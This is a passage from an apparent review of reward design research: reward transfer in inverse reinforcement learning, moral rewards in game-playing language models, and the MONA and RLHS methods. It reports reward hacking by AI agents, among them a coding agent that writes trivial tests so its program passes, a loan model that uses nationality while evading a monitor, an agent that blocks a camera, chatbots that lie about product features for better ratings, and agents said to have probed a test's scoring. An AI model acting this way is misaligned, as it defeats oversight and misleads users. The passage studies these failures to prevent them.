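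Fu and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Since shaping doesn't change the best behaviour, demonstrations in one environment can't reveal whether the inferred reward contains a shaping term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such ambiguities so that designers can check whether they matter for a particular use. For example, a hidden shaping term is harmless if designers only want to retrain the agent in the same environment.

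To remove the ambiguity, Fu and colleagues make the learned reward depend only on the current state. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in all of them. Their expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that depend on Q(s, a).

Their main theorem has four assumptions:

- The true reward r(s) depends only on the state.
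- The learned reward r′(s) also depends only on the state.
- Both rewards have the same optimal policy in the training environment.
- The training environment is "decomposable", meaning that a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states have a direct link if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

The theorem concludes that r′ will have the same optimal policy as r however the transitions change.

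In the depot example, the two houses are linked because the courier can reach either from the depot, but the depot is linked to them only if the courier can also wait there. Without that link, a learned reward could wrongly give 2 at the depot, −1 at house A and −3 at house B. Round trips to A and B would still earn 1 and −1, so nobody would notice the error. If a later environment allowed waiting, the courier would stay at the depot and collect 2 points at every step.

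The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy have values Q that differ only by some function of the state, f(s). Putting this into the equation that defines Q gives

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state, f must be equal in all the next states the agent can reach from s. The links extend this to every state, so f is the same everywhere and r′ differs from r only by a constant. The constant is harmless unless the agent can change the length of the run, as the courier that preferred waiting to delivering could.

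This argument has a gap when transitions are random, because only the averages of f then have to match. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example, for another purpose, that meets all four assumptions but contradicts the conclusion. The example has two states, and whatever the agent does, it lands in the worse one three times in four. Since no action makes a difference, the expert behaves the same way whether the reward is r or −r. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the better state, −r trains it to leave. The guarantee can therefore be relied on only in deterministic environments, which Fu and colleagues assume when they prove that their algorithm recovers the true reward.

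The other theorem is a converse. If the true reward depends only on states, a learned reward that is disentangled from all possible dynamics must also depend only on states. For rewards on actions, this is because an agent with the true reward is indifferent between actions in an environment where they all lead to the same place. A learned reward that scores one action above another would give the agent a preference it shouldn't have. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state as well, but this is too strong. Ng and colleagues had already shown that a shaping term calculated from the state the agent actually reaches is harmless in every environment.

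### The transfer experiments of 2017

In the algorithm that Fu and colleagues built, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to pass for the expert. The classifier scores each step by

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second function, h, absorbs any shaping, and the designers keep only g as the reward.

The researchers first tested it in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and produced optimal behaviour after they changed the transitions. A version that could also score actions learned the advantage instead, and after the change it did little better than a random policy. They then used a maze and moved the opening in its wall from one side to the other. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could score actions sent the agent along its old path,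 which the wall now blocked.

In a harder test, the researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. An ant retrained with the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, 41 percent of the 315.5 scored by ants trained on the true reward. An ant using a policy copied from the intact ant's demonstrations failed to move forwards and scored −58.8.

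Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the version that could reward actions scored 1,839.8.

### When the true reward concerns actions

The courier that keeps to the road is making a mistake only if its designers wanted to protect flowers. If they object to trespassing itself, the short route is still worth 0, the old action penalty is right, and the penalty for crushed flowers wrongly sends the courier across the grass. Both theorems assume that no action is good or bad in itself, so they give no reason against action-level rewards to someone who thinks some actions are.

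Designers can recover rewards on actions from demonstrations if they watch the same expert in more than one environment. For example, an expert who walks around a flower bed but cuts across it once the flowers are gone cares about the flowers, while one who still walks around it objects to entering the bed. Earlier work proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the designers know the expert's policy exactly.

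When demonstrations are limited, the two environments have to differ substantially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their two-state example, in which one action has a slight effect. The pair passes the earlier test, but the negated reward −r still fits both experts almost perfectly. They therefore replace this pass-or-fail test with a measure of how much the environments differ.

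Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It tries each available environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then picks the one that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The paper's guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so if designers leave "entering the bed" off the list, the algorithm will not learn an objection to it.

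### Training a new agent on a preference-learned reward

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. Researchers usually judge a preference-learned reward by the performance of the agent trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward, trained new agents on it from scratch and measured their true returns. They generated the preferences from a known true reward using the Bradley–Terry model, so misunderstandings by human evaluators can't explain the failures.

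On Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues always used 2,000 comparisons but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. When it trained longer, its true return rose but the new agents' returns fell. The researchers suspect that a well-trained agent produces almost only clips of good running, so the fitted reward function learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

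A grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one, showed the problem more directly. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so few comparisons covered it, and the fitted function wrongly gave high scores to some cells there. Some new agents did better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, the false high scores shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

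The reward networks in this grid took only the state as input, so making a reward depend only on the state doesn't prevent such failures. The proofs of Fu and colleagues apply to a reward that already fits the expert throughout the training environment, whereas these networks had to extrapolate to states the data didn't cover. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that averaging may not be the right remedy for larger ones. In another small grid, longer training didn't clearly harm new agents.

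A reward function learned from data with gaps can still work when the environment changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports tests of reward functions fitted directly to the true rewards along an expert's runs. In one changed gridworld, the fitted function would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of 0. In another, an additional goal distorted the function's outputs, but an agent trained on the function still behaved well.

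Later work suggests that starting from a designer's formula helps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to a flawed proxy reward. People compare runs by an agent trained on the current reward with runs by a reference policy, and the fitting procedure favours corrections that lower undeserved scores. Performance broadly held up in new agents trained on the repaired rewards, perhaps because the original formula still gives sensible scores where there are no comparisons. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse with much longer training.

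*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) builds knowledge of the environment into the reward network instead of separating the two. The network also learns to predict what follows each action, using every step the agent takes, so it can treat actions with similar results alike. With only 50 comparisons of a four-legged robot's walking, agents reached 83 percent of the performance that the true reward produced, up from 38 percent without the predictions. This greatly reduces the human effort needed, but it relies on learning how one environment works, and that learning may have to be repeated if designers change the environment.

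### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

A reward that transfers is useful only if the designers retrain the agent in the new environment. If they deploy the agent without retraining, it acts on what it has already learned. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents usually don't learn to pursue reward.

In Turner's account, reward is a signal that adjusts the agent's network, making the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever made the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about getting reward.

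In reply to the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek the goal equally. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. Turner still expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the environment.

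If he is right, choosing between an action-level and an outcome-level reward doesn't determine what the agent will do elsewhere. A courier trained while the flowers were there might have learned to protect flowers, to stay out of the bed or to follow the road. All three habits earn 6 under either penalty. Once grass replaces the flowers, only a courier that learned to protect flowers has a reason to take the short route.

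In the main reply to the essay, a comment, Paul Christiano argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour agents that do this. Byrnes answered that an agent might start to care about the task early on, while the task and the reward still coincide, and then avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward instead. Christiano thought this would require the reward to match the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what people will rate highly. Byrnes accepted that this favours agents that pursue reward, but said other features of training could outweigh a small advantage.

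The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test's scoring worked behaved much as we would expect from Christiano's argument. Their behaviour doesn't refute Turner, though, because earlier training may have directly rewarded probing how a task is scored.

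## Moral rewards on actions and on consequences compared in games

In work presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained the same language model in a repeated game on each of two moral rewards, one based on actions and one based on outcomes, and compared how it played.

### Two rewards for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to each other's earlier moves.

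The action-level reward was based on deontology. It was −3 when the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The outcome-level reward was based on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. It was the sum of both players' payoffs. The table gives both rewards for a player who repeats its last move.

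| Other player | Model | Payoffs (model, other) | Outcome-level reward | Action-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both rewards discourage defecting against a cooperator, but they differ against a defector. There, the rule gives both moves the same reward, while the outcome-level reward favours cooperating because the two players' points sum to 4 if the model cooperates and 2 if it defects. By cooperating, the model loses 1 point and the defector gains 3.

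The sum equals 2 points plus 2 for each player who cooperates. In this game, an agent that maximises the total therefore behaves the same as one that always cooperates, unless its cooperation makes the other player cooperate less.

### Training a language model on each reward

The researchers trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, for 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In some experiments its opponent followed a fixed strategy, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In others the opponent was a language model that was also learning.

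Both rewards taught the model to cooperate. After training on the rule, it almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. It also became more cooperative in general, although the rule gave it no reason to cooperate with defectors. In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model on its own payoffs, which taught it a selfish strategy. Switching to either moral reward then moved it back towards cooperation. This experiment is closer to usual practice, since developers add moral training to models that have already learned other behaviour.

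### Cooperating when it lowers the total

The researchers then had the models play four other games without training them again: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and a coordination game in which both players do best by defecting. The model trained on the rule generally kept to it, while the model trained on the sum often cooperated even where this lowered the sum.

Suppose two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 4 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. Against a defector, the two players' combined score is now 8 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The outcome-level reward still correctly favors defecting here, but the model acted on what it had learned in the old game.

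The model may have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total, because its training never separated the two. It may also have responded to the familiar form of the prompt without properly using the new payoffs, which would be unsurprising in such a small model. Researchers could test these explanations by training the model on several games, including some in which defecting raises the total. If it still cooperated in a new game where defecting raises the total, the more likely problem would be that it can't use the payoffs properly.

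The result fits Turner's claim that a trained agent may have learned a habit that merely accompanied the reward. It doesn't contradict the theorems on state-only rewards, which concern agents retrained in the new environment.

The rule was also easier to satisfy in this test than the goal of maximising the total. A model that always cooperates never defects against a cooperator, so it follows the rule in every game, even if it has not learned to respond to the other player's last move. Always cooperating maximises the total only in games where cooperation helps. The better transfer of the rule is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the rule itself.

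### What each reward has to observe

A program can apply the rule using the model's current move and the other player's previous one, while the outcome-level reward requires both players' payoffs. In a game, the program can look up these payoffs in a table, but a courier's designers would have to measure how much each resident gained or lost. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) addresses this difficulty by seeking cooperation among agents that don't observe one another's rewards.

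The rule needs less information during play only because someone has already decided which move counts as cooperating, and that decision depends on the payoffs. In the coordination example, the rule penalises a player for switching to the move that is better for both if the other player has just cooperated. Two players who start by cooperating and follow the rule would therefore stay at 1 point each when they could have 4.

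The payoffs in the experiment were exact, so the model had no sensor to fool. This means we can't learn from the comparison which reward is harder to game. The experiment also used only one norm and one measure of welfare, although the same researchers had tried others with simpler agents.

### Earlier agents without language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used agents that kept a table of each action's value after each pair of moves. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, Stag Hunt, and the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which both players do worst if neither cooperates. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times.

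By the end of training, agents rewarded for the total and agents penalised for breaking the rule never defected in any of the three games. Selfish agents took advantage of both, and in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma the selfish agent defected while its opponent cooperated. But cooperating raises the total in all three games whatever the other player does, so these experiments couldn't distinguish maximising the total from always cooperating either.

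The utilitarian and rule-following agents cooperated with selfish opponents for different reasons. The utilitarian agent did so because cooperating with a defector raised the two players' total payoff from 4 to 5. All the values in the rule-following agent's table started at 0, cooperating never changed them, and defecting against a defector carried no penalty, so after an opponent's defection both actions had a value of exactly 0. It always cooperated with defectors, probably because of how the program broke ties.

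Another outcome-level reward measured equality between the players:

1 − |difference between the payoffs| / (sum of the payoffs)

The equality reward is 1 when both players cooperate, but also when both defect, even though both would be better off cooperating. Two agents trained on it ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although much longer training slowly led to cooperation. They even achieved less equality than agents trained on the total or on the rule, because they sometimes exploited cooperative opponents while still learning.

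Tennant and colleagues suggested that mixing selfish and moral rewards might make agents harder to exploit. One mixture in their language model study added the model's own payoff to the reward from the rule. Against a cooperator, the combined reward is 3 for cooperating and 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the other player repeats its last move, the model therefore earns the higher reward in a single round by copying that move.

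### Choosing defectors to avoid breaking a rule

The rule had a stranger effect when agents could choose their partners. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, simulated groups of 16 agents with nine kinds of reward. In each group, eight agents shared one kind and the other eight each had a different one. In every episode, each agent saw what the others had last done, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

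Where rule-followers were the majority, they learned very early to cooperate almost all the time, but they mostly picked aggressive partners, who then defected against them. Overall cooperation in that group settled at about 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent where utilitarian agents were the majority. The utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate. Rule-followers earned the fewest points in the game of all the types.

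Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent can't break a rule against betraying cooperators if it only plays with defectors. In their experiments, agents chose a move at random 5 percent of the time, so even a fully cooperative agent defected by accident in 2.5 percent of rounds. Each betrayal carried a penalty of 5 points, so this agent lost an average of 0.125 points per round with a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing with a partner who had just defected. The agent had no other source of reward, so this small difference was enough to make defectors the better choice of partner.

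A courier penalised for breaking promises has a similar incentive never to make any. The problem arises when a penalty applies only in certain situations, because an agent can reduce it by avoiding those situations. Not all action-level rewards have this problem. In the same study, agents that earned 5 points for cooperating with anyone had no reason to prefer defectors, and the group where they were the majority also reached about 70 percent cooperation.

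### MoralReason and the labelled action

Two-move games leave out most of what makes moral decisions difficult, including how people describe the situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Some versions added a moral theme, such as protecting privacy, or a risk that the agent wouldn't survive. The models' behaviour varied with these details. All the models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly because the latter lets a player contribute only part of what it has.

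An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a model on written dilemmas instead. They used 680 scenarios, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about every scenario from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics standpoint, and chose an action as the label for each standpoint. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

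An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, for each moral theory. The reward was +3 for choosing the labelled action, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. The model also received 0.3 for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points, whether or not its reasoning made sense. A wrong answer with enough of these words therefore scored 1, less than the 3 points for a right answer with none.

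The utilitarian reward, one of three, scores whether the model chose the act that Claude considered best from a utilitarian standpoint. It is therefore an action-level reward, like the deontological one, rather than a sum of people's welfare. If Claude misjudges the consequences of killing the wounded soldier, the trained model learns the mistake, because nobody observes what would have happened. The experiment compares two sets of labels for actions, so it can't show whether it is better to reward actions or outcomes.

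The researchers kept only scenarios on which the three theories disagreed, 119 for training and 50 new ones for testing. They measured how well the model's choices matched each theory and converted the results into three scores that add up to 1.

| Training target | Score for that theory before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
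| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The conversion behind these scores exaggerates differences, so the scores aren't the share of dilemmas the model got right. The amount of exaggeration depends on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, for instance, a lead of about 10 percentage points for virtue ethics over two tied theories would produce the scores seen before training. The researchers also picked the best score on the test scenarios, which makes the result look better. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell, while training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue ethics score.

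An and Du argue that the earlier language model study trained its model so much, and tested it on games so similar to the training game, that it's hard to tell whether the model generalised. Their own test is more varied, but its scenarios come from the same collection as the training scenarios, and the same model labelled both. A model could also have improved its utilitarian score partly by choosing the second option more often, because the utilitarian label fell on that option in 41 percent of scenarios, compared with 25 percent for the deontological label. This would resemble what happened in the games, where always cooperating looked the same as choosing actions for their effect on the total.

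### Combining fixed moral rewards with learned ones

All these moral rewards are fixed before training, which makes them easy to inspect and cheap to apply, since nobody has to judge the model's behaviour as it learns. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, acknowledge that fixed rewards are simple and can't adapt to users with different values. Rewards learned from preferences can adapt, but they leave the values implicit and are expensive to collect. The researchers therefore propose using both after a model's initial training, so that it respects a user's moral preferences while relying on a foundation of values that anyone can read.

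In their earlier manifesto on hybrid approaches, Tennant and colleagues place methods on a continuum from fixed rules to fully learned values and recommend methods in the middle. They warn that someone could corrupt the data a system learns its values from, and that fine-tuning may only add a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unchanged model. A fixed reward guards against corrupted preference data to some extent, because its formula doesn't depend on that data. But it is also applied through fine-tuning, so it could produce the same wrapper.

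The proposal still needs a way to weigh its two parts. If designers add them, a large enough learned reward will outweigh the fixed penalty. If they make the rule a hard constraint, the user can't override it, even in a game where following it leaves both players worse off. A learned reward could help with the rule-followers' choice of partners, because people who saw an agent seeking out defectors would probably object. But the reward would need to cover that choice as well as the moves in the game, and the people comparing the runs would need to see whom the agent had turned down.

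## Judging an action before or after its outcome is known

An evaluator who scores an action before seeing its results gives foresight feedback, which is a forecast. Scoring it after seeing the results is hindsight feedback. Christiano's overseer, Hugh, used foresight, while Silver and Sutton preferred hindsight, such as the judgement of a cake by someone who has eaten it.

Two papers disagree about whether it is safer to judge an action before or after its outcome is known. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that evaluators should judge in advance because an agent can learn to manipulate the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that evaluators should wait because an agent can manipulate their forecast of the results.

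### Gaming in one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues call specification gaming single-step if one undesired action earns a high reward. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's mistaken opinion to get a better rating. In multi-step gaming, the agent needs at least two steps of an undesired strategy to get the high return. The courier does this when it covers the garden camera and then drives through the flower bed. Covering the camera uses a step and gains nothing by itself, while driving through the bed in full view loses 8 points.

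Gaming a reward over several steps can be much harder to detect. An early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that people have never seen. Designers usually respond to gaming by changing the reward, which they can do only if they notice it.

### How MONA trains an agent

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise its reward plus all the later rewards:

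r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer can see why they would help. Her approval must not depend on observing the action's outcome.

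Suppose the overseer forecasts the return the courier will earn after its first step. If the courier starts along the road, it loses 1 point for the step and she forecasts 10 − 3 = 7 for the rest, a total of 6. If it covers the camera, it also loses 1 point, but she forecasts only 10 − 4 = 6 for the rest, a total of 5, because it is still 4 steps from the door by road. The courier therefore takes the road. This works even if she doesn't recognise the trick, as long as she sees no benefit in covering the camera.

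Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what each agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could set directly to get a higher score. They use the same kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. When an ordinary agent acts at step i, it has an incentive to control the state and reward at that step and every later one. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state, immediate reward and approval at step i, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

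The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent might take the first step of a trick by accident because that step looks good, and the rest could then be easy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. Scoring each step separately, as in process supervision, therefore did not distinguish MONA from ordinary training.

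In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward rose with the share of these tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming this reward heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward but worse results on separate, better tests. The researchers had artificially weakened the model at the start by telling it that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good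 at the problems for training to improve it.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only its summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. It earned 1 and a wrong decision earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

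Ordinary training led the model to use nationality without alerting the monitor. It scored above 0.4, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had no effect on it. The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were similar. This makes the loan experiment better evidence for short-sighted training than for the value of approval.

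The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 cells in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. An agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that the researchers had set up to block the camera every time.

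The overseer's approval in this grid was unrealistically good because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added random errors, the MONA agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead improved its performance, and even with large errors, the agent did well without gaming at some planning horizon. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely plan further ahead. Outside an experiment, however, designers won't know how many steps the simplest trick takes.

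A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, and ended up bidding the same way as agents trained with MONA.

### Why gaming returned with simulated results

Designers might want to check the overseer's forecasts by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A model that stayed fixed during training read each summary and made the decision, and they used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The model being trained began using nationality again.

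This arrangement stopped the model from coordinating with its own later step, but the model could still influence the frozen step. Any summary that led to a higher-scoring decision earned more approval, whether or not a person could see why. The score favoured decisions based on nationality, so approval calculated from it did too.

The same thing happens to the courier if a simulator plays out the drive through the flower bed after the courier covers the camera. The simulated camera shows no damage, so the approval for covering it is 10 − 2 = 8. The total is 8 − 1 = 7, more than the 6 for taking the road.

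The researchers therefore rank methods of approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out plans she couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to estimate how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. She could also consult a prediction market, although traders might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it by a trick. Running the whole plan in the real world and using the final reward as her approval would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

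### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, but it can do more than copy its overseer. Suppose approval equals the return an expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action with the best expected result in each state. If approval equals the return an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. Both proofs measure success by the reward used in training, so they don't guarantee good behavior if that reward is flawed.

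Like Christiano's approval-directed agents, a MONA agent misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move little approval.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that myopic training lowers performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval, but it concludes that such training significantly reduces the scope for gaming.

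For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to improve monitoring first and did not recommend MONA. They warned against using a monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined approval that comes from a trained program instead of a nearly perfect overseer. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to gaming. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

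| Training | Gamed the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files released with the original paper, so they confirm what the files contain but don't show that a new training run would give the same results. The last row comes from Heath's own training, which lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to game it, and Heath acknowledges that this may explain the absence of gaming. Most settings also had only one run.

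The learned approval also differs from MONA's original idea in that someone has to identify examples of gaming to train the second classifier. MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't have to recognise gaming at all.

### Why a forecast can reward bad advice

The usefulness of advice depends on what a person does with it. A customer might rate a shopping chatbot highly at the end of a conversation, then discover a week later that the television it recommended lacks a feature she needs. Liang and colleagues argue that training on immediate ratings encourages chatbots to make customers too optimistic. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

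In their model, the conversation ends and the user then acts for some time. Her utility is the discounted sum of her rewards over that time. Let EU(s, z) be her expected utility if the world is in state s and her state of mind after the conversation is z, which includes her beliefs. The state s covers facts such as what the television can do. The two kinds of feedback average the same quantity over different probabilities:

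Foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], using the user's own beliefs about s

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], using a world model's probabilities for s

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen. When an action is judged in hindsight, the conversation can still change what the user buys, but not how well the purchase turns out.

For example, suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely claims that a television has the feature she needs, and she believes this with 90 percent probability. If she buys it, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model gives the television only a 10 percent chance of having the feature, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest chatbot that persuades her to buy nothing scores 0 on both. The lie therefore scores higher than honesty under foresight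 feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

The designers have to keep the conversation out of the world model's input, or the chatbot's claims could distort the simulated outcome as well. Liang and colleagues point out that if the conversation is kept out, the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model, even if that model is inaccurate. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the world model consistently overrates.

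The simulation also has to run long enough. The researchers prove that looking N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If these differ by 1 point and γ is 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An adviser whose advice has effects many years later would need a much longer simulation than a shopping assistant.

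### Advice about shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama language models to give advice on products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had access to the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about the features. A larger Llama model played the user and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes.

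The utility measure was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if her choice lacked the feature she required. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if she paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest one was $1,438, her utility was 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The table gives the final results for one model trained on the shopping task, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

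| Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no choice scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated users bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a set whose resolution wasn't specified and claimed it was 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest set that had 8K resolution.

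The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots trained in each way. Each person made one pretend purchase decision and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
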